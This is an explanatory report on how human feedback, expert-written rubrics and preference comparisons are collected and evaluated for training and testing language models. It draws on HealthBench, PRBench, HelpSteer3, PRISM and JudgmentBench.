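Correctness accounted for nearly all of this. Its correlation was 0.8525, and squaring that gives the share of variance it explains by itself, 72.7%. Adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raised the total by about 0.3 percentage points. The developers report that each attribute made a statistically significant contribution, but with 37,000 answers even a tiny contribution can be significant. Coherence may still matter to users even though it added little here, since most of these answers were coherent, with a mean score of 3.3, and the incoherent ones were probably often incorrect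 too.

Helpfulness scores had a standard deviation of 0.98, so with 27% of their variance unexplained, the formula's predictions would typically be off by 0.98 × √0.27, or about half a point. Part of this error may come from qualities missing from the list, such as tone or originality. Another part may come from using the same weights for every prompt, since extra detail improves some answers and spoils others, and a single weight for verbosity averages these effects. The rest is inconsistency in the scoring. Each answer had only one annotator, so the data aren't enough to separate these causes.

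The 73% is also hard to interpret, because the same person gave an answer all five scores. An annotator who likes an answer may score it higher on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. General criteria seem especially prone to this. *ExecRubrics* (2026), which proposes a more formal kind of rubric, cites earlier research on assessment in which vague criteria led raters to rely on their overall impression.

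*HelpSteer* did not test for a halo effect, but figures from its successor, HelpSteer2, suggest that something like one was present. If an annotator's errors on correctness were unrelated to their errors on helpfulness, the correlation between the two scores could be no higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities, meaning how well two annotators agree on each score. Agreement on both scores was about 0.47 in the first round of HelpSteer2, which would limit the correlation to about 0.47. The correlation in *HelpSteer* was 0.85. Its annotators may have been more consistent, but to reach 0.85 without shared errors, they would have had to agree better than HelpSteer2's annotators did even after heavy filtering.

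Annotators can make the same error on two scores without a halo effect. For example, an annotator who overlooks a false claim will reasonably score both correctness and helpfulness too high. One way to measure shared error would be to have one group score correctness and another score helpfulness, and see how far the correlation falls. Coyne's proposal to give each dimension its own annotators would already split the scoring this way.

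### A rubric for each prompt

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025 to test how well models handle health questions, has a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 conversations. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Together they covered 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, and the rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria. However, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Dissecting HealthBench*, found that 85% of the conversations are in English and note that most are synthetic, so they may lack the odd phrasing and changes of subject of real patients.

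Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), which used HealthBench to test Google's AI-written search summaries, gives two examples. An answer earns 7 points if it "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose. In the roughly 3,500 conversations graded in that study, the median rubric had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria were penalties.

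Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test in a public library of model evaluations, classifies 39% of the criteria as completeness, 33% as accuracy and only 8% as clear communication. The weight on completeness may encourage long answers. HealthBench also includes 34 consensus criteria, which physicians strongly supported and which describe important general behaviours, such as referring an emergency promptly. At least one applies in 3,671 of the conversations.

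Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals for *PRBench*, a similar test in law and finance. Lawyers needed a law degree, and finance experts needed a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. One expert wrote a question and its rubric, and another in the same field reviewed and edited it. An automated check then looked for breaches of the writing rules, and staff read a random sample. Finally, an independent expert judged whether each criterion was valid, and 93.9% of the criteria passed.

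The choice of weights is more open to dispute. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing medical test, objects that HealthBench's physicians weighted some criteria above others without a transparent reason. *PRBench* had experts choose one of six levels of importance before picking a number within it. Criteria the answer must meet to succeed get 8 to 10, those that clearly strengthen it get 4 to 7, and optional extras get 1 to 3. The negative weights mirror these, with −8 to −10 for errors that make an answer invalid or harmful. Choosing a level first probably makes experts more consistent, though it still doesn't explain why a criterion deserves 9 rather than 8.

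### Working out a score

HealthBench divides the points an answer collects by the most it could have earned:

score = (sum of points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points).

An answer "meets" a negative criterion when it has the fault the criterion describes. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) apply a rubric with such criteria to DR. INFO, a medical assistant developed by their company, Synduct. In one example, a clinician describes a patient with haemophilia, a disorder in which blood does not clot properly. The patient is still bleeding into a joint after treatment with clotting factor, and their blood pressure is falling. The table shows the result for DR. INFO's answer and two invented variants that add an instruction to call for emergency help.

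| Criterion | Points | DR. INFO's answer | With a call for help at the end | With a call for help at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Never says to call for help | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, out of 25 | | −3 | 7 | 17 |
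| Score | | −0.12 | 0.28 | 0.68 |

The reward and penalty tied to calling for help form a three-step scale: early, late and never. Adding one sentence can raise the score by 0.8, far more than any of the other medical content. That seems right for an emergency, but it results from the physician's weights, not from the formula.

A weighted sum also lets strengths make up for faults. An answer that mentions fluids and gives a correct dose, but never says to call for help, gets 7 + 8 − 10 = 5 points and still scores 0.2. Larger penalties make faults harder to offset. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents summarise clinical research, an agent loses 6 points for one fabricated citation, more than the 5 it earns for correctly stating both the direction and the size of a treatment's effect.

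Developers treat negative scores differently. Both Inspect Evals and Akyürek and colleagues let individual answers score below zero and limit only the average to the range from 0 to 1. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each negative score to zero before averaging. The three answers in the table average 0.28 by the first method and 0.32 by the second. The difference matters little in a test, but it could matter more if the scores served as rewards in training. Under the second method, DR. INFO's answer and one that also left out the fluids and scored −0.4 would both earn 0, so the model would get no signal that the first was less bad.

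### Do graders agree on whether an answer meets a criterion?

Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, and OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 grades answers against them, one criterion at a time. To check the model's grading, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 of the physicians on whether particular answers met the consensus criteria.

The measure of agreement was macro-F1. For one label, such as "met", F1 combines how often the grader is right when it uses the label with how often it uses the label when it should. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't score well by always choosing the more common label. Physicians marked 77% of verdicts as "met", so a grader that always answered "met" would be right about 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44. GPT-4.1 reached 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on a random sample of 3,000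 verdicts, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707, and the physicians scored 0.681 against one another.

The judge therefore matched physicians about as well as they matched each other, which is not a very high standard. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians split in 22.5% of cases, even though most cases had only two graders, and estimated that 22% of physician pairs disagreed on average. With 77% of verdicts "met", two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so 78% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.38.

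Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the cause of the disagreement. Some physicians were stricter than others, but this accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and discarding the votes of seven outliers hardly changed the disagreement rate. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the other 82% was specific to the case. Physicians tended to agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and to split on borderline ones. The odds of a split were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medical evidence was uncertain. Developers could reduce disagreement by giving graders fuller conversations, but probably not by much, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

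More specific criteria may be easier to apply. In *PRBench*, where experts wrote each rubric for a single question, two experts grading the same answers reached an average kappa of 0.59, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.61 with the experts. HealthBench covered different subjects and used different graders, so the comparison with its 0.38 is only suggestive. The same *PRBench* experts had agreed on the validity of 93.9% of criteria. Experts seem to agree more easily on what an answer should cover than on whether it does, though the 93.9% isn't corrected for chance.

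### What makes a good criterion

The rules that Akyürek and colleagues gave their experts are typical. Each criterion should be correct, test only one thing (they call this "atomic"), and contain all the information a grader needs. Most readers should reach the same yes-or-no verdict when they apply it to a given answer. Together, the criteria should cover everything a perfect answer contains, but they should not overlap, because a model would then be penalized twice for one mistake.

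For the headache question, a hurried expert might write "gives accurate and clear safety advice, including the daily limits". This breaks most of the rules. A grader would not know what to do with a clear answer that gives the wrong limit, or with one that gives the limit for paracetamol but not for ibuprofen. The grader would also have to know the limits already. A better version splits it up:

- States that an adult should take no more than 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours.
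- States that an adult should take no more than 1.2 g of ibuprofen in 24 hours without medical advice.
- Advises people who have had a stomach ulcer not to take ibuprofen.

The criterion in the invented feedback record, "daily limit for both drugs", also breaks these rules, because it leaves no way to record that an answer gave only one of the limits.

*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) contains rules for a language model that drafts medical rubrics. One rule replaces "mentions the creatinine value" with a requirement that the answer correctly give creatinine, a measure of kidney function, as 0.9 mg/dL. The original wording would pass an answer with the wrong value. Under the same rules, if experts could dispute a conclusion, the criterion should test the reasoning instead.

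It is harder to meet the requirement that a rubric be complete. Physicians who wrote rubrics for the Chinese medical test *ClinConsensus* (2026) found in a pilot that short rubrics missed the core of a case and long ones spread the score over minor details. They settled on 30 criteria per case. The median in *PRBench* was 16 for finance and 17 for law. Splitting a criterion also changes its weight. If an expert divides one 5-point item about drug safety into three and gives each 5 points, drug safety counts three times as much, though nobody has decided that it matters more.

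Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed more about criteria with evaluative language, such as "appropriate", but wording, criterion length and answer length together explained only about 1% of the disagreement. Their study covered only 34 criteria, all fairly general, so criteria as specific as a dose in milligrams might still reduce disagreement more.

### Criteria that support a preference label

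Developers can also use criteria to produce or check a preference between two answers. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, did this for a test of reward models on Chinese legal questions. They started with questions that had a reference answer and collected responses from about 30 language models. They then built each pair in four steps:

1. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote a rubric for the question, based on the reference answer, the task instructions and the relevant law.
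2. A program or a language model scored the responses from 0 to 100. For a predicted prison sentence, the program deducted one point for every month by which the prediction was wrong. For most other tasks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview applied the rubric.
3. The researchers paired responses with clearly different scores. The better one had to lead by at least 10% and rank in the top half.
4. A master's student in law compared the two responses. The researchers kept the pair only if the student preferred the one with the higher score.

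This left 1,331 pairs. The students had to judge mainly by the rubric, but they could use their own judgement when two responses did about equally well on it and one contained, for example, a serious professional error. They could compare the models' reasoning only if the final answers were close. They could use a language model to understand a long question, but not to assess the responses. If they thought a rubric was faulty, they had to explain why in a note.

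One question is about what a government office should do if a company does not pay a fine of 70,000 yuan. The rubric has three items. The office should send a written demand with the amount, payment method and deadline. It should charge an extra 3% of the fine per day, up to the amount of the original fine, and notify the company of this. If the company neither challenges the decision nor complies with it, the office should apply to a court within three months. The preferred response gives the 3% rate and the upper limit but leaves out the three-month deadline. The rejected one describes the written demand in more detail but gives no rate. Each item combines several facts, against the usual advice, so Gemini's score depended on how much credit it gave a response that met only part of an item.

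The researchers had annotators check 5% of the pairs again without seeing earlier labels. Annotators agreed with one another on 79% of pairs (84% excluding ties) and with the automatic label on 80% (86% excluding ties). Agreement between annotators ranged from 65% for legal analysis to 96% for drafting documents, though these figures come from small samples. For drafting tasks, the guidelines also gave annotators the judge model's reasons for its scores, which may have steered them towards the same choice. Because annotators worked mainly from the rubric, their agreement with Gemini shows that both applied it in a similar way. The researchers would have needed lawyers to choose without seeing the rubric to find out whether it captured what lawyers value.

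The test results suggest that specific content matters. With the reference answer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 chose the preferred response in 91.8% of pairs, up from 86.9% without help, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 80.5% to 88.7%. Rubrics that the models wrote for themselves did not consistently improve accuracy, perhaps because they were too general. However, some of the improvement from reference answers was expected, because the rubrics used to produce the labels came from the same answers.

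### How developers and experts negotiate

Published rubrics seldom show how much the experts changed. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on a project where this process was observed directly. For 12 weeks in 2025, Szymanski worked with a university team of three developers who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The team needed criteria for an LLM judge that would score the chatbot's advice.

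The developers wrote the first draft of the criteria from online guides to good practice, but found it too generic. One of them guessed that their own criteria would get the evaluation to six out of ten, and that experts could raise it to nine. So they held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid teaching experts. The experts edited the draft, compared the LLM judge's scores with their own view of the same answers, and then tried the chatbot.

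Where the experts disagreed with the judge, they clarified the wording, adjusted the scales and added context. But they couldn't rerun the judge to see whether an edit had helped, so they made only small changes and kept the draft's structure. Some also lost track of the task. One kept thinking about their own wishes for the chatbot, and had to remember that the judge was assessing the chatbot while the experts were assessing the criteria. Another wanted to see the draft beforehand, to have time to relate it to real consultations. Both problems seem fairly easy to fix, and one expert suggested a live version in which the group could change a criterion and immediately see the new scores.

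After the workshops, the developers made more and more of the decisions. They asked experts to score chatbot conversations, but the experts soon found it too tedious to read each one in full, decide which criteria applied and justify every rating. The developers took over the scoring, reasoning that they now knew how the experts would rate the conversations. They also reworded the judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the human ones. If nearly all answers got full marks on a criterion, they considered dropping it, because it did not help them tell their chatbot from a rival model.

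That is sensible when the only aim is to compare two models. It is riskier for a criterion about a rare but serious fault, such as revealing something a lecturer had said in confidence, because a long run of perfect scores is what a developer would hope to see. In Coyne's terms, the developers had hired the experts for their evidence but ended up extending the experts' judgement themselves, and nobody checked how well they did it. This was one small team at one university, and the researcher was a member, so other teams may work differently. *EvidenceAgentBench* does follow a similar order, but it gives the experts more power. Its author drafted the rubrics, and physicians are now marking each criterion "keep", "edit", "delete" or "unsure". One type of criterion does not count until a physician has confirmed it.

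The amount of expert time required helps explain why developers take over. The three workshops used about nine hours of expert time and produced one list for all of the chatbot's conversations. The law students who worked on *LEGALREWARDBENCH* spent 560 hours on verification, or about 25 minutes for each pair the researchers kept, not counting the time spent writing the rubrics.

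## How are prompts and answers varied?

Annotators can judge only the answers that a developer shows them. Developers therefore vary the requests in a data set by topic, difficulty, language, task or point of view, which is called prompt diversification. They also try to collect varied answers. The data can then cover more tasks, contain clearer contrasts between answers, or include more kinds of people. Experiments give fairly good evidence that clearer contrasts help, but results on covering more tasks are mixed. The evidence on including more kinds of people is about which finished model a group would choose, not how training changes a model.

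### What narrow data can't teach

Suppose a reward model scored answers by adding up their correctness and their warmth, each with a weight. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, which would be

a − b = w₁ × (difference in correctness) + w₂ × (difference in warmth).

If the two answers in every pair are equally warm, the last term is always zero, and the annotators' choices contain no information about w₂. Real reward models are far more complicated but have the same problem. Two nearly identical answers get nearly the same score whatever the model has learned, so training on them hardly changes the model. The annotator's choice between them may also be nearly random.

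Narrow prompts make it easier for a reward model to learn an accidental pattern, such as a preference for longer answers. In a set of how-to questions, the longer answer may usually be the more complete one, but adding requests for one-line summaries makes length a worse predictor. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, tests for such shortcuts. Each item has four answers in different styles and twelve prompts, with three wordings for each style, so a reward model can't do well by favouring the same style every time.

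### Where the prompts come from

The simplest method is to pay people to write prompts. Scale AI wrote about half of the 10,459 prompts in *HelpSteer*, and templates produced the rest. NVIDIA's researchers gave extra weight to five tasks on which their earlier models had done poorly: rewriting, summarising, classifying, extracting information, and answering questions about a supplied text. Those models had been trained on data from Open Assistant, whose volunteers, the researchers suspected, avoided such tasks because the prompts are long. Each of eight tasks seems to have received about 10% of the prompts, with the remaining 20% split among the five weak ones, which would bring each of those to about 14%. The answers were much less varied, since a single NVIDIA model wrote all four answers to every prompt.

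Developers can also collect prompts from real conversations. ShareGPT contains about 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered before April 2023, and WildChat contains a million, collected up to April 2024. Real prompts show what people ask, but developers don't always want them in their natural proportions. The open-model project *Olmo 3* (2025) limited WildChat to 35% of its prompts. In stratified sampling, a more systematic method, the developer sorts prompts into groups, such as topics or levels of difficulty, and draws a chosen number from each.

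Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, combined 63,967 instructions from six existing collections, including 20,000 from ShareGPT and ten per task from most of FLAN, a large collection of language tasks. For each instruction, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17. The pool included several sizes of the same model family, because large and small versions tend to write in a similar style but differ in quality, which makes style a poor guide to quality. They also gave the models different principles to follow, so that the answers would differ more. GPT-4, rather than people, judged the answers, but researchers still use the prompts in work on human feedback. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which models of deliberately unequal strength answered 4,000 of them.

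None of these methods is designed to find prompts on which people's values differ. To find such prompts, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let annotators write their own but steered the subject. They asked each participant to hold two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected the participant's values, and two about something people in their community disagree on. Requests for controversy produced more conversations about abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict, while unguided conversations were more often about recipes and travel. Other data sets, such as CoVal, also use value-sensitive prompts.

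### HelpSteer3-Preference

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combined real conversations, stratified sampling and specialist annotators. It presents the NVIDIA dataset that includes the program for scrambling a sentence. NVIDIA had gathered the prompts and answers to train models that criticise and edit drafts, which *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes. The team then collected preferences on the same prompts and answers.

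| Subset | Comparisons | Source of prompts | Grouped by | Extra requirement for annotators | Kappa after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | WildChat | Topic and complexity | None | 0.896 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | WildChat | Topic and complexity | A relevant degree | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | ShareGPT | Programming language | Work experience in software | 0.897 |
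| Multilingual | 8,063 | ShareGPT | Natural language | Fluency in the language | 0.857 |

The code subset covers 14 programming languages, and the multilingual subset covers 13 natural languages. The coverage is uneven because the team kept roughly the proportions found in ShareGPT. Python accounts for 38% of the code comparisons and Chinese for 30% of the multilingual ones. Bash, a language for giving commands to a computer, accounts for 1% of the code comparisons, or about 90. No prompt combines two areas, so there are no coding questions in Korean, for example.

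Seventeen models wrote the answers, and two different models answered each prompt. The models ranged in size from a version of Google's Gemma with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 with 340 billion, so the answers in many pairs must have differed clearly in quality.

More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. They could search the web but not use a language model. Under the guidelines, they were to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the question about ibuprofen and paracetamol would not have been included. A developer who needs feedback on such questions has to find another source.

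Wang and colleagues argue that difficult prompts need specialist annotators. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists even though they had the strongest language models. This suggests the companies found specialists' labels worth paying for, but it doesn't show how much better those labels are than a careful generalist's.

### Do more kinds of task make a better reward model?

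The team trained reward models from the same starting model, Llama 3.3 70B, on different parts of the data, then measured how often each preferred the right answer on two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the wrong answer is longer or has more formatting than the right one, so a reward model that favors length or formatting will do badly.

| Training data | Comparisons | RM-Bench overall | RM-Bench hard part | JudgeBench |
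|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 78.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 52.2% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 82.4% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
| General, science and code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| All four | 40,476 | 78.5% | 71.9% | 68.9% |

The best results are well above those of earlier reward models, the strongest of which scored 70.1% on RM-Bench and 64.3% on JudgeBench. Part of this improvement comes from the newer starting model, which scored 77.3% and 68.6% when trained on the older HelpSteer2-Preference data.

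The comparison between subsets gives only limited evidence that variety helps. The three English subsets together did better than any one of them alone on both benchmarks, but the combined set was also larger, and the team did not compare mixtures of equal size. Adding the multilingual data lowered both scores. The full set did no better than the science subset, which is about an eighth of its size. When the team left out one subset at a time, the JudgeBench score rose in every case, by 1.4 to 4.8 points. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each score comes from a single model.

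The multilingual result is the most surprising, because the benchmarks test chat, mathematics, code, reasoning and safety, not languages. The multilingual reward model seems to have done better mostly because answer length affected it less. It was no better than the English model at finding errors when both answers were short, picking the right one 84.7% of the time against 84.6%. But when the wrong answer was long and the right one was short, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model's only to 78.3%.

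It isn't clear that language diversity caused this. The multilingual annotators worked for Translated rather than Scale AI, judged older prompts from ShareGPT, and read shorter answers. They also gave milder preferences, which Wang and colleagues attribute either to how the two companies trained their annotators or to easier prompts. The team could have separated these causes by asking both companies to label some of the same pairs.

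The comparison of specialists with generalists has the same problem. The science subset gave a slightly better RM-Bench score than the general one with about a quarter of the data, but the two subsets differed in both prompts and annotators. The similar kappa values are also inconclusive, because the team calculated them after filtering. No comparison in the paper isolates the effect of expertise.

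The code subset shows how a specialist's criteria can differ from a benchmark's. Experienced programmers labelled it, yet the reward model trained on it scored 65.5% on the code part of RM-Bench, below the 68.5% of the model trained on science questions. It scored 54.8% on the code part of JudgeBench, though this may mean little, because the published scores are consistent with a test of only 42 pairs. The team attributes these results to the benchmarks counting only whether the code is correct, while the guidelines also told annotators to consider comments and coding style. Comments make an answer longer, which may be why this model scored 94.0% when the right answer was the longer one but 52.2%, close to chance, when it was the shorter one.

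Benchmarks for reward models may also fail to measure how useful a model is in training. The team used the English and multilingual reward models to train Llama 3.3 70B further, then tested the results on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests where another language model judges the answers. The score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model, but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one, which had done better on RM-Bench. The two training runs also differed in prompts and duration, so the reward models may not account for the whole gap.

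The team also trained generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score. These more flexible models may handle mixed data better. On JudgeBench, the version trained on all four subsets scored 75.1%, compared with 73.4% for English alone and 72.3% for multilingual alone. One would expect this if standards differ somewhat between subsets and writing a critique helps the model choose the right one. However, producing one score takes more than 100 times as much computation.

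*Olmo 3* also reports that increasing the share of coding prompts, starting from a nearly uniform random sample of 100,000 prompts, made the trained model worse at coding. The paper's explanation is that the model improves because of the contrast between paired answers, and the number of prompts in a subject doesn't determine how large that contrast is.

### Making the answers differ

The usual way to get several answers is to sample them independently, from one model or from several. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this produces enough variety for a model to learn different people's values. In the paper's example, a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every sampled reply is secular, annotators can't express a preference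 for a religious one.

The researchers used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One contrasts traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, with secular-rational ones. The other contrasts survival values, such as economic and physical security, with self-expression values, such as tolerance and individual autonomy. They showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India everyday prompts, each with answers written to reflect different values, and asked them to pick their preferred answer. They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' answers were secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41% of participants' preferences.

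This figure probably makes the models look less popular than they are. The researchers also offered participants an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B, but left out the cases in which people chose it. People chose it 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from choosing among the four answers at random. Many people evidently like the ordinary answer, but a large minority don't, and a data set that contains only ordinary answers can't record what they would prefer.

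Making a model's choice of words more random did not reliably make its answers more varied. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for four answers to a user who was procrastinating and wanted to chat, all four agreed cheerfully and most asked what was on the user's mind. The answers varied more when a single instruction asked for four responses "that represent diverse values". One suggested working on the task for just five minutes, and another said that life isn't all about productivity. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Across models, it raised the share of four-answer sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival answer from 30% to 53%.

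The researchers then tested whether the added contrast affects training. They used the prompts from PRISM to prepare three versions of the data, with answers sampled independently from one model, sampled independently from 21 models, or generated by one model asked for diverse values. GPT-4o labelled each version by choosing the answer that best reflected a given value. After training a model on each version, the researchers used GPT-4o again to compare its answers with those of the original model. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B's answers reflected the value better after training with DPO. A result of 50% means no change.

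| Value to learn | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, diverse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

This is the clearest evidence for any of the three gains, because only the answers changed, not the prompts or the judge. The researchers repeated the test with a larger model and three other training methods. In 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model, one model asked for diverse answers beat the 21 models sampled independently, although some differences were small.

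The experiment has limits, though. GPT-4o stood in for the annotators, and it applied a single value consistently, as no person would. It also judged only which answer reflected that value better, so a trained model could win while giving worse advice. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) did measure quality. The researchers prompted Llama 3.1 8B for several different answers to each of 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and also tried making its word choice more random. A separate reward model scored the answers from both methods lower. The paper concludes that variety doesn't help by itself, because some of the varied answers are worse.

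Worse answers can still be useful as the rejected answer in a pair. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares data sets built with answers from different pools of models. Using only the 15 largest of 30 models hurt the trained model substantially, presumably because their answers were too similar in quality. A pool of the five largest and the five smallest did about as well as all 30. These results are compatible with the success of value-diverse answers if paired answers need to differ in whatever the developer wants to teach. Pairing a strong answer with a weak one helps a model learn correctness, but it won't teach the model about people's values, such as whether a mourner would like a prayer.

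### Including more kinds of people

PRISM shows how much the choice of annotators can matter. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to match the populations of Britain and the United States. In 8,011 conversations, participants scored answers from 21 models on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", with no guidelines on what made an answer good. The dataset links each score to a profile of the person who gave it.

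The ranking of the models depended on who was judging and what they had asked about. One Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and one Llama model ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of this variation is noise, because even random groups of 100 participants produced quite different rankings.

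The researchers also simulated panels that each chose one model for everyone. In the United States, panels of 100 men tended to choose models that served other participants less well than those chosen by representative panels. Panels of 100 white participants tended to choose models that the whole population rated higher on average than representative panels' choices, but that left non-white participants worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would therefore have favoured the all-white panels. No choice could satisfy everyone, since even the most popular model was the participant's favourite in only 45% of its opening rounds, usually against three others.

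These simulations chose among finished models, so they don't show that training a reward model on more varied annotators leads to a better assistant. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that recruiting varied people is not enough. Its version with 21 models used PRISM's original answers, and models trained on those answers learned little about a value even when the labels expressed it with perfect consistency.

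Their own data set, Community Alignment, is meant to combine varied people with varied answers. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the five countries of the survey, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first round of each conversation, annotators chose among three answers that reflected diverse values and one ordinary answer. They were instructed to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company or other people might value. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions on the same answers differ.

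Recruiting in several countries may add less variety in values than expected. In the survey, preferences on everyday prompts were similarly spread in all five countries, and most of the variation was between people in the same country. Recruiting evenly within a country was also difficult. Annotators over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software, and 69% of those in India were men. The researchers ran a second round to recruit under-represented groups and selected a subset of 2,215 people who roughly match their countries by age, gender and ethnicity, though not by education. All annotators had to read instructions in English, so even the balanced subset leaves out people who speak only Hindi or Portuguese.

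## Do criterion scores and overall preferences favour the same answers?

When criterion scores and overall preferences favour different answers to the same question, it is hard to tell which is right, because the two methods define a good answer differently. One way to compare them is to write answers in a planned order of quality and see which method recovers that order. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with practising lawyers in *JudgmentBench*.

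### Thirty legal tasks judged two ways

The tasks come from a private collection belonging to Harvey, a legal AI company. They represent work at large commercial law firms, such as drafting questions for a first client interview or finding the contract clauses that a change of ownership would trigger. Legal experts had already written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts had reviewed it. Some criteria deduct points for faults such as invented facts.

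Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 do each task at three levels of quality. The instructions named six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity) and asked for an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" degree of all six. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience judged that the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work. The researchers deliberately kept the levels close together. When GPT-5.4 compared answers from neighbouring levels, it picked the intended better answer in 69 of 100 pairs for one pair of levels and 67 of 100 for the other. With some other ways of creating the levels, it did so in up to 90 of 100.

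Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each level and either scored all three on the rubric or compared them in three pairs. The lawyers alternated between the methods from task to task, producing 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

| Measure | Overall preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
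| Mean rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Tasks with "good" above "intermediate", after pooling | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "good", after pooling | 83% | 53% |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "intermediate", after pooling | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Preferences did better on every measure and took less than half the time. The time saving depends on having few answers, though. Three answers make three pairs, so the lawyers made the same number of judgements either way. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and comparing them all at this pace would take about 86 minutes, against 47 minutes for ten rubric scores. A developer can reduce the comparison time by comparing only some of the pairs.

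No lawyer used both methods on the same task, so the study can't show how often one person's scores and preferences agree. But the published shares limit how often the pooled results can have agreed. Comparing three pairs of levels on each of 30 tasks gives 90 cases. Pooled preferences gave the intended order in 82 of them, and pooled rubric scores in 51. Depending on how these cases overlap, and ignoring exact ties, the two methods favoured the same level in 43 to 59 cases (48% to 66%), compared with the 50% expected if they chose at random.

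### Why pooling widens the gap

The methods look fairly close on single judgements, at 67% and 54%, but very far apart on rank correlation. The percentages are win rates, which measure how often one judgement favours the answer at the higher level, with a tie between two rubric scores counting as half. For the rank correlation, Yang and colleagues combined all the judgements on a task, by averaging the rubric scores and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the preferences, and then compared the resulting order of the three levels with the intended one. A perfect match gives a correlation of 1, swapping two neighbouring levels gives 0.5, and a complete reversal gives −1. Random orders average 0.

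A small advantage in individual preferences becomes a large one when they are pooled. On each task, every pair of levels received about 17 preferences. If each is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 93% of the time, close to the 91% (82 out of 90) in the pooled results. If each is right 54% of the time, the majority is right only 64% of the time. Much of the gap between 0.908 and 0.150 therefore comes from majority voting, which amplifies a difference of 13 percentage points in individual accuracy.

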